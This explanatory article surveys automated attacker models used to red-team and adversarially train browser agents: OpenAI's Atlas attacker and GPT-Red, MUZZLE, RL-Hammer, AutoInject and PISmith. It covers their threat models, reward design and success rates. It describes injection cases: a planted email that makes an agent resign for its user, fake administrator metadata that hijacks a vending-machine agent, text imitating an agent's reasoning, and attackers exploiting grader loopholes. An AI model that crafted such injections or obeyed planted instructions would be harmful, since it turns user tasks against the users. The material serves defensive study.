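# Automated attacker models that generate prompt injections for training browser agents

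## Browser agents, prompt injection and adversarial training

A browser agent is a language model that reads web pages, as text or as screenshots, and clicks, types and navigates for a user. Strangers write most of what it reads, and they can attack it through prompt injection, which means wording a page, an email or a comment so that the agent drops the user's request and carries out the attacker's. Developers defend against this partly by attacking their own agent and training it to resist the attacks that work. Human testers can write these attacks, but developers increasingly use attacker models, which are language models prompted or trained to produce injections against a chosen agent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that the company built to target the agent in its Atlas browser. *GPT-Red* (Wallace,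 Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger one, also from OpenAI.

### One task, step by step

A browser agent asked to write an out-of-office reply starts with two pieces of text it has reason to obey: the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and the user's request. It takes in the current state of the browser, writes some reasoning and issues an action. The browser performs the action and returns a new state, and this repeats until the agent has no further action to issue. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the agent's context at any step as a single sequence containing the system prompt, the user's task, and every earlier action and observation. Whatever the agent has read therefore stays in its context and can influence each later action.

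BrowserGym gives researchers a common interface for testing web agents. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) extended it to cover many existing benchmarks. Its observations illustrate what "the state of the browser" means in practice. They include the page's structure as text, a screenshot, the list of open tabs, the conversation with the user and, if the last action failed, the error message. The agent can respond by clicking an element, pressing a key, clicking at screen coordinates or sending the user a message.

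To set up the out-of-office reply, the agent might open the mailbox, read the emails there, find the right form, type the text and save it. Untrusted content enters when the agent reads the emails. The systemprompt and the request come from parties the agent works for, but an observation can contain text from anyone who has emailed the user.

OpenAI demonstrated the consequence with this task. Its attacker model placed an email in the user's inbox containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The agent found the email while drafting the reply, treated the instructions as authoritative, and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the out-of-office message. OpenAI then used the attack to harden the agent. TechInformed reported that the updated defences flagged the attempt in the last part of the demonstration.

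Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they operate directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data, according to *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). A planted email and the user's request both reach the model as text in the same channel. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), the security researcher Charlie Eriksen says that an ordinary browser avoids this problem by treating the web as untrusted by default, whereas an agentic browser lets content shape its behaviour.

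Browser agents are also unusually exposed. OpenAI lists emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and arbitrary web pages among the places where an agent may encounter hostile text. Anthropic points out that the range of possible damage is wide too, since an agent that can open web addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files can do all of those things for an attacker. Such attacks have already appeared outside the laboratory. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to trick agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

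### Why refusing is the wrong answer

Wallace and colleagues distinguish two forms of prompt injection. In a direct injection, the user types text meant to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the text is in third-party content such as a web page, a retrieved document or tool output. The resignation email was an indirect injection, which is the main kind that threatens browser agents.

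Prompt injection and jailbreaking share some techniques and are often confused, but they call for different responses. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and asks for something the model should not provide, such as help with malware, so refusing is a correct answer. In an indirect injection, the user's request is reasonable, but an attacker has planted hostile text in material the agent needs. Refusing to continue would stop the attack but leave the user's task undone. The agent should ignore the planted text, keep using the data around it and finish the task.

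The out-of-office task can end in four ways:

| What the agent does after reading the planted email | Attacker's task done | User's task done |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the planted text and writes the reply | No | Yes |
| Stops, or declines to continue | No | No |
| Sends the resignation letter and never writes the reply | Yes | No |
| Sends the letter and also writes the reply | Yes | Yes |

A browser agent must ignore an injection and continue its task. With a jailbreak, stopping is also acceptable, so a model with good refusal habits can still be a poor browser agent. Wallace and colleagues build this distinction into their training rewards. Against jailbreaks, the defender (the model under attack) earns reward by refusing or answering safely. Against injections, they want it to ignore the malicious instructions and solve its original task.

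The last outcome in the table deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the user sees the finished reply and has no reason to look further. In the public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), participants had to get the agent to do something harmful while its final message to the user gave no sign of it. They succeeded against all 13 models, in settings that covered tool calling, coding and computer use.

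### Training on attacks, and running out of them

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks against it so that it learns to resist them. The early work was on small image classifiers. For agents, the developer sets up a simulated task, plants an injection in one of the observations, and updates the model's weights so that it completes the user's task anyway. He et al. describe several ways to do the update. The developer can train the agent to copy the actions it takes on the same page without the injection, train it to prefer a faithful response over a hijacked one, or use reinforcement learning to reward runs that finish the user's task and leave the attacker's undone. In all of these, the developer knows where the injection is and what it is for. That information is unavailable after release, when it is not even certain that an injection is present.

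The method needs attacks, and for some time researchers supplied them by hand or from templates. That source runs dry fairly quickly.

One problem is that people write new attacks too slowly to supply a training run, which can use many thousands of examples across many kinds of task. The 464 participants in the competition just mentioned made 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, or about one in 31. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes another contest, which offered $200 for the shortest working injection on each challenge and a further $14,000 in prizes for the five best competitors. A large developer can easily afford such sums, but the supply of attacks would still be too slow. Wallace and colleagues argue that collections from human testers, prompted models and real incidents are limited in size, so models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in them and stay vulnerable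 to an adversary who adapts. For example, a model that has seen the same opening formula in hundreds of planted emails can score well by distrusting that formula, without having learned anything about whose instructions to follow.

Collections of attacks also become less useful over time. Anthropic announced in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that it was retiring an older red-teaming benchmark. Its card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, explains that its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the benchmark barely distinguished between them. Anthropic also warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. The competition's organisers expect their own data to become outdated in the same way and plan quarterly updates. They released 95 attacks that had worked against Qwen, an open model family, but against none of the closed models,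 so a recorded attack may reveal one model's weaknesses but very little about the next model's.

Automated attackers address the supply problem because a trained attacker model can generate thousands of successful injections across tasks, and the developer can train it again when the agent changes. In co-training, also called self-play, the attacker and agent learn at the same time. Eriksen told Nolan that red-teaming and AI-based vulnerability hunting "can catch obvious failures" but leave the basic dynamic unchanged. OpenAI also considers prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, unlikely ever to be fully solved. Training against automated attackers can make hijackings rarer, but it does not enforce a separation between data and instructions. The useful evidence is therefore how often hijackings occur, and those rates need careful interpretation.

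### What the rates measure

Three measures recur in this research. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the injected task. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.

Many of the published figures come from AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which agents use software tools to handle email, banking, travel bookings and team chat while some of the data they fetch contains injections. The first version paired 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases; *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives the number of pairs as over 900. Program code determines whether an attack succeeded by checking, for example, whether money has left the account. Debenedetti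 and colleagues chose this over a language model judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. AgentDojo's agents call functions and receive text instead of looking at a browser window, so its results are evidence about browser agents only by analogy.

An attack success rate means little by itself. An agent that halts at the first suspicious sentence would score zero but be useless, which is why the two utility measures are reported alongside it. An agent can also score low because it is incompetent. When Debenedetti and colleagues ran their first tests in 2024, the more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection had worked. Those models are long out of date, but any incompetent agent can appear secure for the same reason.

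Research groups also disagree about how to score a run in which the agent completes both the user's task and the attacker's, so two papers can use the same terms and score the same run differently. Debenedetti et al. credit the agent with utility under attack only if it finishes the user's task without harmful side effects, while He et al. credit it whenever it finishes the user's task. In the human contest in *The Attacker Moves Second*, an attack counted only if the agent completed both tasks, a stricter requirement than the one applied to the paper's automated attacks.

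Repeated attempts can make even an unreliable attack likely to succeed. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and more than a 99% chance in a hundred.

Real attempts are not independent, but the attacker's success rate still rises steeply with repeated tries. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan found that strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If attempts were independent, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. The most likely reason they are lower is that the average includes some scenarios where attacks succeed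 easily and others where they fail however often the attacker tries.

Anthropic's browser-use figures for Claude Opus 5 show the same clustering. Its attacker had ten attempts in each of 129 browser environments. With extended thinking on and the product's extra safeguards off, 3.70% of attempts succeeded. If successes had been independent and equally likely in every environment, about 40 environments would have had at least one. Only 11 did (8.5%), and in those 11, about four in ten attempts succeeded. With the strongest safeguards on, no attempts succeeded in any environment. Wallace and colleagues would report 8.5% as the attack success rate, because they count cases in which at least one attack succeeds, while He and colleagues would report 3.70%, because they count attacked runs.

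The denominator can also differ in other ways. In an earlier post on its Chrome extension, Anthropic gave its attacker 100 attempts per environment and computed the success rate only over the attacks that each model encountered. The rate also depends on the kind of system, so a low rate in a coding test provides very little evidence about a browser agent. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model worked through a graphical interface, with extended thinking and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

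It is harder to say how many attempts a real attacker gets. Anthropic describes its own tests as deliberately permissive, since outsiders usually cannot practise on the exact deployment they want to attack, and repeated failures make detection more likely. But it also notes that one payload on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it, so an attacker who plants a page does not have to retry against a single victim. If a thousand agents each visit the page once and the injection works on 5% of visits, a single attempt compromises about fifty of them.

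## What an attacker model sees, may change and can try

Anyone who plants text for an agent to read works under three limits: how much they know about the agent, how much of its input they control, and how often they can test before the real attack. A developer building an attacker model has to set these limits, and security researchers call the result a threat model. Someone who posts an injection in a forum comment doesn't know whose agent will read it or for what task, controls only the text of that comment, and may never find out if the injection fails. A developer attacking its own agent can give the attacker model far more knowledge, control and chances to test. The attacker model will then find more attacks, some of which outsiders could not carry out.

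### Templates, strings and searches

The simplest automated attack is a fixed template. A person writes the surrounding text once, a program inserts the attacker's goal, and every agent is tested on the same text. WASP, a 2025 benchmark for web agents, is typical. According to *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026), WASP's designers wrote the templates by hand and also chose the page and the position of the injected text. Templates take little effort to use and make it easy to compare agents, but they use no information about the agent under attack.

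Token-level optimization treats the injection as a string of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. A program changes the string piece by piece, keeping changes that make the attacker's desired output more likely, so the result need not read as a sentence. Wallace and colleagues note that such methods often require access to the model's internals, take many queries and transfer poorly to new models. They regard these methods as a complement to their own approach.

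A language model can also run the search. It reads the agent's response, identifies what went wrong and writes another injection. If developers only prompt this model, its weights never change. *AGENTVIGIL*, by Wang, Siu and colleagues, describes a related search that starts from a collection of seed injections and chooses which to develop using Monte Carlo tree search, which divides effort between options that have done well and options it has barely tried. Developers can also train the attacker, so that its successes and failures change its weights. *AdvAgent* describes an attacker that learned by reinforcement learning from the behaviour of web agents, without access to their internals.

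### MUZZLE, a prompted attacker for web agents

Researchers at Northeastern University and Mozilla built MUZZLE to find injections in working web applications without human help. Suppose a user asks an agent to answer open issues in a software repository. MUZZLE first runs the agent without any injection and records every exchange between the agent and its language model. It then uses this record to rank the places where an outsider could add text, based on whether the agent will see the text, what privileges the attacker needs and how much text fits. MUZZLE also has the agent carry out the attacker's goal, such as adding a stranger as a collaborator, as an ordinary task to identify the steps the injection must make the agent take.

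MUZZLE then puts a placeholder in the best-ranked place and runs the agent again to find the model request where the placeholder enters the context. It can then test candidate injections with little compute by swapping each one into that request and checking whether the model's next step departs from the user's task. MUZZLE puts promising candidates on the page for a full run. If the agent reads the injection and ignores it, MUZZLE rewrites the text. If the text never reached the agent or was cut off, MUZZLE moves to the next place on its list.

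An outsider can record the agent's exchanges without privileged access by installing the same agent and monitoring its network traffic. Planting the finished injection requires only an ordinary user account.

The 44 attacks that Syros and colleagues report are the runs, out of 100 in their main experiments, that ended in a complete hijacking. They ran each combination of goal, model and agent five times, so some of the 44 share a goal. The agents had no dedicated defence against injection and ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B, all well behind current models, so the success rate is weak evidence of how vulnerable today's products are.

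In the 55 runs that used GPT-4o with the main agent, MUZZLE's first attempts produced 9 complete hijackings. One round of revision brought the total to 14, and further rounds to 18. In another 25 runs, the agent adopted the attacker's goal but didn't achieve it, sometimes because it returned to the user's task partway through.

MUZZLE's injections also beat WASP's template, succeeding in 26 of 30 runs against 6 of 30. The test somewhat favored MUZZLE, because it used goals for which MUZZLE had already found a working attack. A smaller experiment, on one goal and with revision switched off, helps separate the effects of position and wording. Every injection failed in a randomly chosen place, and every injection failed in the issue title because the text exceeded the character limit. In the place MUZZLE had picked, the optimized injection worked in two of five runs, while the template and the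 bare instruction failed. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that position and wording both matter.

One representative MUZZLE search took about 15 minutes, and over a third of that time went to setting up and resetting the simulated websites. The models don't learn from the search, so they are no more skilled when they start the next one.

### The Atlas attacker and its simulator

The attacker that OpenAI described in December 2025 also tests and revises, but OpenAI trained it to do so, using reinforcement learning. It works in a loop:

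1. While reasoning about its target, the attacker drafts an injection and sends it to an external simulator.
2. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had met that text during its task. OpenAI calls this a counterfactual rollout.
3. The simulator returns the agent's full reasoning and the actions it took.
4. The attacker uses this trace to revise the injection and runs the simulation again. After several rounds it commits to a final version.

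A trace is much more useful to an attacker model than a pass-or-fail result. When a planted email fails, the agent may never have opened it, may have read it and judged it suspicious, or may have started the attacker's task and then stopped. A pass-or-fail result doesn't distinguish these cases, although the first calls for a more visible email and the others for different wording.

OpenAI's attacker model produced the planted email that made an agent resign on its user's behalf. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* calls the example hypothetical. No real employee resigned, but OpenAI presents the exploit as a concrete one.

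OpenAI reports that the attacker can steer an agent through harmful workflows far longer than sending one letter, lasting tens or even hundreds of steps. It also reports that the attacker found strategies absent from both the company's human red-teaming campaign and outside reports. The post gives no success rates and no comparison with an attacker that lacks the simulator, so readers have to take these claims on trust.

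### What hidden reasoning is worth

OpenAI's attacker model can read the agent's raw reasoning, which the company does not show users. OpenAI argues that this access gives the attacker an "asymmetric advantage" and improves its odds of staying ahead of outside attackers.

The argument is plausible because someone attacking Atlas from outside can watch what the agent does and read its messages, but has to guess why an injection failed. Monitoring network traffic, as MUZZLE does, would not supply all the missing information, because reasoning that a provider keeps on its own servers never crosses the attacker's network.

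The size of the advantage remains unclear because OpenAI has not published a test of the same attacker with and without the reasoning traces. Its later experiments with GPT-Red compare attackers that can and can't query the defender, which measures the value of feedback in general.

GPT-Red learned to plant text that imitates the agent's own reasoning, so that the agent mistakes the attacker's plan for a conclusion it has already reached. Access to the agent's real reasoning ought to be especially helpful for this attack. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers discovered the same attack in concurrent work, so any lead over outsiders was short in this case.

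Access to hidden reasoning probably makes the search faster, but OpenAI's attacker may still miss attacks that outsiders find. Outsiders are numerous, try different things, and need only one attack that the developer missed.

### GPT-Red's limits and tools

OpenAI published a much fuller threat model for GPT-Red. The attacker may change either a single tool response (content that a tool returns to the agent) or a small set of unprivileged files. If the agent is searching the web, GPT-Red can replace one search result. If the agent is making slides, GPT-Red can add or alter a few inessential files, such as downloaded market reports. GPT-Red may not change files that hold the user's standing instructions. For agents that work from screenshots, the developers choose a region of the page in advance, such as a banner advertisement or a block of comments, and the attacker supplies an image for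 it.

GPT-Red typically sees the user's latest message and the original content it is about to replace. It may also query the defender a limited number of times. The results sometimes include the defender's entire run, and often the probabilities the defender assigned to each token. Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access, meaning that the attacker doesn't see the defender's weights, but it is still generous, because few outsiders would get a full run or token probabilities from a commercial agent.

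The attacker has two tools. A terminal lets it write files and run code, and a query tool sends a file containing a draft attack to the defender. The software inserts the draft at the agreed position, runs the defender from there and returns the outcome, along with feedback from judge models. GPT-Red can then edit the file, which uses fewer tokens than rewriting the whole attack. When it finishes revising or runs out of time, it submits one attack. Only that attack counts, and the training process discards the trial queries.

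GPT-Red can also use the terminal to automate its experiments. In one text-only task, the defender had instructions to classify a message by the first car brand named in it. GPT-Red wrote a script that tried five framings of the same trick, five times each. Four framings worked every time and the fifth worked once. Making those 25 calls through the query tool would have filled much more of the attacker's context.

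### Why invalid attacks must earn nothing

An attacker model that earns reward whenever the agent does something harmful has easier options than writing a persuasive email. It could rewrite the user's request to ask for a resignation letter. An obedient agent would then send one without making a mistake, and training it to resist would teach it to distrust its user. The attacker could also change how the search tool works, which no website owner can do, or delete facts the agent needs so that the task fails. These changes would all score well without giving the agent practice at telling planted instructions from genuine ones.

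Wallace and colleagues therefore fix the position of the attack and reject submissions that break the rules. The rules may require an attack to match the format of a real tool response, for instance, or to stay under a certain length. Programs and language models check the attacks, and an invalid attack earns zero reward. When the attacker replaces an image, the new one must preserve the facts and labels that the agent needs to answer the user. Wallace and colleagues describe the checks as highly effective based on a qualitative assessment, but publish no error rate.

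Wallace and colleagues' own examples show how hard it is to close every loophole. In one direct-injection task, the system prompt told the defender never to output emojis, symbols or pictograms in Unicode, the standard that covers nearly all written characters. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The automatic grader would mark such a reply as a violation, although most people would say the defender had done nothing wrong. The researchers describe these ambiguous cases as common tricks among their attackers. A defender trained on many of them would partly learn the grader's quirks.

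Because the developers usually choose the injection's position, GPT-Red rarely practices choosing where to write, which was a large part of the attack in MUZZLE's experiments. This limitation matters little for training the agent, which has to ignore injections wherever they appear, but it matters more for estimating how often real attacks would succeed.

### Revising compared with starting afresh

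Querying the defender takes a lot of compute, so Wallace and colleagues tested whether the feedback is worth having. They compared independent attempts by the attacker with the same number of sequential attempts, where it could revise after each query. The attacker was an internal OpenAI model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and the researchers prompted it without updating its weights. The defender was a GPT-5-series model. A test case counted as broken if at least one attack succeeded.

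Sequential querying broke more cases for the same number of queries, and its lead grew as the number increased. A hypothetical example suggests how small improvements between attempts could produce this lead. Ten independent attempts at 5% each have about a 40% chance of at least one success. If each revision instead adds two percentage points, the tenth attempt has a 23% chance, and the chance of at least one success in ten rises to about 78%. Revision also helps in cases where the attacker's usual approach has almost no chance of working.

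The experiment used conversations, without web pages or tools, in which the attacker tried to make the defender break its system or developer instructions. MUZZLE's rise from 9 to 18 hijackings suggests the same for web agents, though Syros and colleagues did not compare it with putting the same effort into fresh attempts.

### GPT-Red against human red-teamers

To compare GPT-Red with human red-teamers, OpenAI rebuilt scenarios from the 2025 competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* on an internal copy of its platform. With GPT-5.1 as the defender, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans, according to OpenAI's July 2026 post announcing GPT-Red. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when prompted to write a single attack without querying the defender. It did considerably better with a tool for querying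 the defender, but not as well as GPT-Red.

The two sides worked under similar rules in some respects and quite different ones in others:

| | Competition participants | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| What they could edit | One fixed slot | One fixed slot |
| Testing before submission | Yes, through a web interface | Yes, through the query tool |
| Targets | 13 models under random aliases | GPT-5.1 |
| Experience of the target | Whatever they picked up while competing | Trained against earlier GPT models, up to GPT-5.5 |
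| Hiding the attack from the user | Required | Not specified |

The human participants saw the conversation up to the point of attack and the exact action they had to cause, and they could watch the agent respond before asking for a score. On average, they made about four attempts for each one they submitted. GPT-Red could get more detail from each query than they could, and it could run experiments by script.

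The concealment rule may matter a great deal. In 34 of the 41 competition scenarios, a judge model also scored the agent's final message, so an attack could fail because the agent mentioned something odd to the user. If OpenAI's copy scored only the harmful action, GPT-Red had an easier task than the human participants. Those participants ranged from beginners to experts and chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a small number of skilled people disproportionately influenced the results.

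The 84% and 13% are also hard to compare with the competition's own figures, which range from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. The competition's figures are shares of all attempts, whereas OpenAI describes its figures as shares of scenarios. The competition included computer use, but only 8 of its 41 scenarios involved a graphical interface, so we can learn fairly little from the comparison about browser agents in particular.

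Wallace and colleagues caution that the result does not make GPT-Red universally better than human red-teamers, since people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss. This reservation is substantial because the test fixed the goal and the slot in every scenario. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is better controlled, as both models attacked the same defender on the same platform. It supports the narrower conclusion that query access makes an attacker model stronger, and that training it to use that access makes it stronger still.

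Another test removed some of that structure. Each attacker worked on ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, choosing which to try next and applying what it learned on one to the others. GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy tasks but stalled on the harder ones, where GPT-Red continued to make progress.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a live agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office and talks to customers over Slack. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on, then attacked the real one. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for 50 cents too, and cancelling another customer's order. The attack used fabricated metadata that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. An injection developed in simulation can therefore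 work on a deployed agent, at least when the simulation is a close copy, which an outsider would first have to build.

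## How reinforcement learning trains an attacker

GPT-Red and the Atlas attacker get part of their skill from reinforcement learning, which repeats a short cycle many thousands of times. The attacker model reads an attack goal, and usually the user's task, then writes an injection. The agent runs with that injection in place. A checker returns 1 if the agent did the injected task and 0 if it didn't. The training algorithm then changes the attacker's weights to make injections like the successful ones more likely.

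The cycle needs only a score, while many token-level methods need gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the model's output. Even an agent's developer can't easily compute gradients when the agent alternates between writing text and calling tools, as He and colleagues point out.

### Scoring injections against each other

Most published attackers are trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several injections for the same goal and compares their rewards. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) explains why it uses GRPO instead of two older algorithms. Proximal policy optimization trains a second model to predict future reward, which takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. Direct preference optimization learns from pairs of outputs labelled better and worse, and reliable labels are hard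 to produce for injections.

GRPO gives injection i in a group an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here rᵢ is the injection's reward, r̄ is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the injection more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the attacker writes eight injections and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one of the eight succeeds, it gets about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38, so an individual success has more effect on the training update when successes are rarer.

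If all eight injections in a group fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all eight succeed, but by then the attacker has little left to learn. An attacker whose injections work 1% of the time has only about an 8% chance of at least one success in a group of eight. At 0.1%, the chance is below 1%, and nearly all the computing goes into groups that don't improve the attacker.

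Wen and colleagues ran into this problem, known as sparse reward, when they tried GRPO without modification. Their attacker succeeded about 60% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with no special defence. Its success rate stayed near zero against commercial models and models trained to resist injection, however long they trained the attacker.

Three methods get around sparse reward in different ways. Wen and colleagues' RL-Hammer trains against an easier model as well as its target, so that some injections earn a reward. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) describes AutoInject, which uses another language model to judge which of two failed injections came closer to succeeding. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward unchanged and instead changes how the attacker explores and how much it learns from a rare success.

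| | RL-Hammer | AutoInject | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker model | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Qwen, 4 billion |
| Training data | 310 cases from InjecAgent | One AgentDojo task and goal at a time | 100 question-answering examples, or agent tasks |
| Injections per group | 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Reward | Success against a hard and an easy target | Success, user's task completed, comparison score | Success only |

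### RL-Hammer and the easier target

RL-Hammer trains on InjecAgent, a set of test cases in which the agent has only two tools, one for the user's task and one for the attacker's. The agent reads a tool output containing the injection and decides what to do next. A program then parses the reply and checks whether the agent called the attacker's tool with the right parameters.

To deal with sparse reward, Wen and colleagues trained the attacker against an easy model and a hard one together from the start. They had found that an attacker trained first on the easy model overfits to it and earns almost no reward after switching to the hard one. Partway through training on the easy model, though, it occasionally wrote injections that also worked on the hard one, which led them to train against both. An injection earns 1 if it works on both models, α if it works only on the hard one, 1 − α if it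 works only on the easy one, and 0 otherwise.

If α is one half, and two of eight injections fool the easy model but none fools the hard one, those two earn 0.5 each. Their advantages are again +1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale of the rewards. If the hard model had been the only target, the attacker would have learned nothing from this group. If one of the two also fools the hard model, its advantage rises to about +2.33 and the other's falls to +0.90. The attacker first learns to write injections that fool at least one model, and training then most strongly reinforces those that fool both.

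Before training, RL-Hammer's attacker succeeded in none of the 100 InjecAgent test cases against GPT-4o or GPT-5. After training, it succeeded in 98% against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5, apparently with one injection per case. Training against GPT-5 required GPT-5-mini as an additional target. Wen and colleagues write that RL-Hammer reached at least 80% against every target, but their results show 72% for GPT-5 and 77% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

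These attackers are often specific to the model they were trained against. The attacker trained against GPT-4o succeeded 56% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1% of the time against GPT-5 and never against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A developer who wants attacks that work on its own agent therefore has to train the attacker against that agent or a very similar one.

*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a case from InjecAgent that gives an idea of what the attacker learns. The user asks the agent to open a recipe page, and the planted text asks it to transfer $500. The paper reports that an undefended Llama-3.1-8B ignores the bare request. After 20 passes through the training data, RL-Hammer kept the request but surrounded it with assurances that authorization was complete and a demand to act without explaining. That version worked on the undefended model but failed on the hardened agent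 the paper proposes.

On AgentDojo, where the agent has many tools and the tasks are longer, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Wen and colleagues gave the agents the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests, GPT-4o completed only 63% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 40%, so a good part of the remaining resistance came from the agents' inability to carry out the tasks.

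Training the attacker takes many queries. With 310 cases, eight injections per case and 40 passes through the data, the attacker writes about 99,000 injections, and the software must run each one against every target. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a provider might notice so many hostile queries and ban the account. A developer attacking its own model doesn't face that risk.

### AutoInject and the near miss

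AutoInject keeps the best injection it has found so far. A second language model, usually GPT-4o-mini, compares each new injection with that one, reasons about which is more likely to work and gives a verdict. The score is the probability this model assigns to the new injection being better. Two injections that both fail can still get different scores, so GRPO can learn from them.

The full reward is a weighted sum:

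R = 0.7 × attack success + 0.3 × user's task completed + γ × comparison score

The weight γ starts at 0.8 and falls in steps to 0.1 once the attacker has used half its attempts, so that real successes count for more when they become available. The second term favours hijackings that leave the user's task intact, so the attacker has to know whether that task was completed. Chen and colleagues accept that this is realistic mainly for developers and for attackers practising on a copy they control.

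AutoInject learns much less than the other two attackers. In practice it is a search that also updates a model's weights. Each injection starts with a fixed template that impersonates the user, and the model adds at most 30 tokens. AutoInject trains separately for each pair of user task and attack goal, running the agent up to 260 times and stopping early if an injection gets the agent to complete both.

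On AgentDojo's 949 pairs, AutoInject's success rate was 58% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5% against GPT-5 nano, compared with 23.6% and 1.6% for the best fixed templates. The comparison favors AutoInject because a pair appears to count as a success if any of AutoInject's injections worked, while each template gets only one try.

Chen and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks are more informative, because they give every version the same number of attempts and take parts of the method away:

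| | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Without the comparison score | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Without updating the attacker's weights | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Without either | 90.5% | 17.4% |

Sampling many injections accounts for nearly all of the attacker's success against the easier model, but training with the comparison score roughly doubles the success rate against the harder one. This fits the sparse-reward explanation, because the comparison score helps most where real successes are rarest.

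Chen and colleagues also report that GPT-5 nano completed 90.2% of users' tasks under attack but only 80.4% with no attack present. They attribute the higher rate under attack to the reward for leaving the user's task intact. Repeated attempts probably explain part of the difference. A pair receives full credit if the model completes both tasks under any of the pair's injections, and a model that often fails a task may finish it on one of many tries.

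The test of AutoInject on Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model fine-tuned to resist injection, covers only 32 difficult pairs. AutoInject succeeded on seven of them, and the best template succeeded on one.

### PISmith and the rare success

Yin and colleagues trained PISmith against the smaller Meta-SecAlign-8B and found two ways plain GRPO fails on such a target. First, the attacker's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices at each token, falls too low. When almost every injection fails, training on the few successes pushes the attacker towards their exact wording. It starts to produce near copies, and if those don't work on other tasks, it no longer varies its injections enough to find ones that do. Second, the many unsuccessful injections in a group outweigh the one that worked, so the attacker learns too little from it.

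PISmith addresses the first problem by rewarding the attacker for entropy. The bonus applies only when entropy drops below a cap, because an attacker rewarded for unlimited variety soon writes gibberish. The bonus is up to ten times larger when few attacks succeed, and shrinks to its base level once half of them do.

For the second, PISmith multiplies the advantage of each success by a factor that depends on the mean reward, r̄. With Yin and colleagues' settings, the factor is 1 + 4 × (0.5 − r̄) / 0.5 whenever r̄ is below 0.5. In the example with two successes in eight, the factor is 3, so each success gets an advantage of +5.20 instead of the +1.73 from plain GRPO. The failures stay at −0.58.

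The multiplier has no effect on a group with no successes, so it depends on the entropy bonus to produce some. Experiments on 13 text benchmarks support this. The full method succeeded on 87% of single attempts, compared with 57% without the multiplier, 9% without the entropy bonus, and 5% for plain GRPO.

Those benchmarks test question answering, document search and summarization, not agent tasks. The injections are meant to make the model add an advertisement or a phishing link, or falsely report that a service has failed. Yin and colleagues trained the attacker on 100 question-answering examples from one benchmark, and it also worked on the other 12. RL-Hammer averaged 48% with the same attacker model and data.

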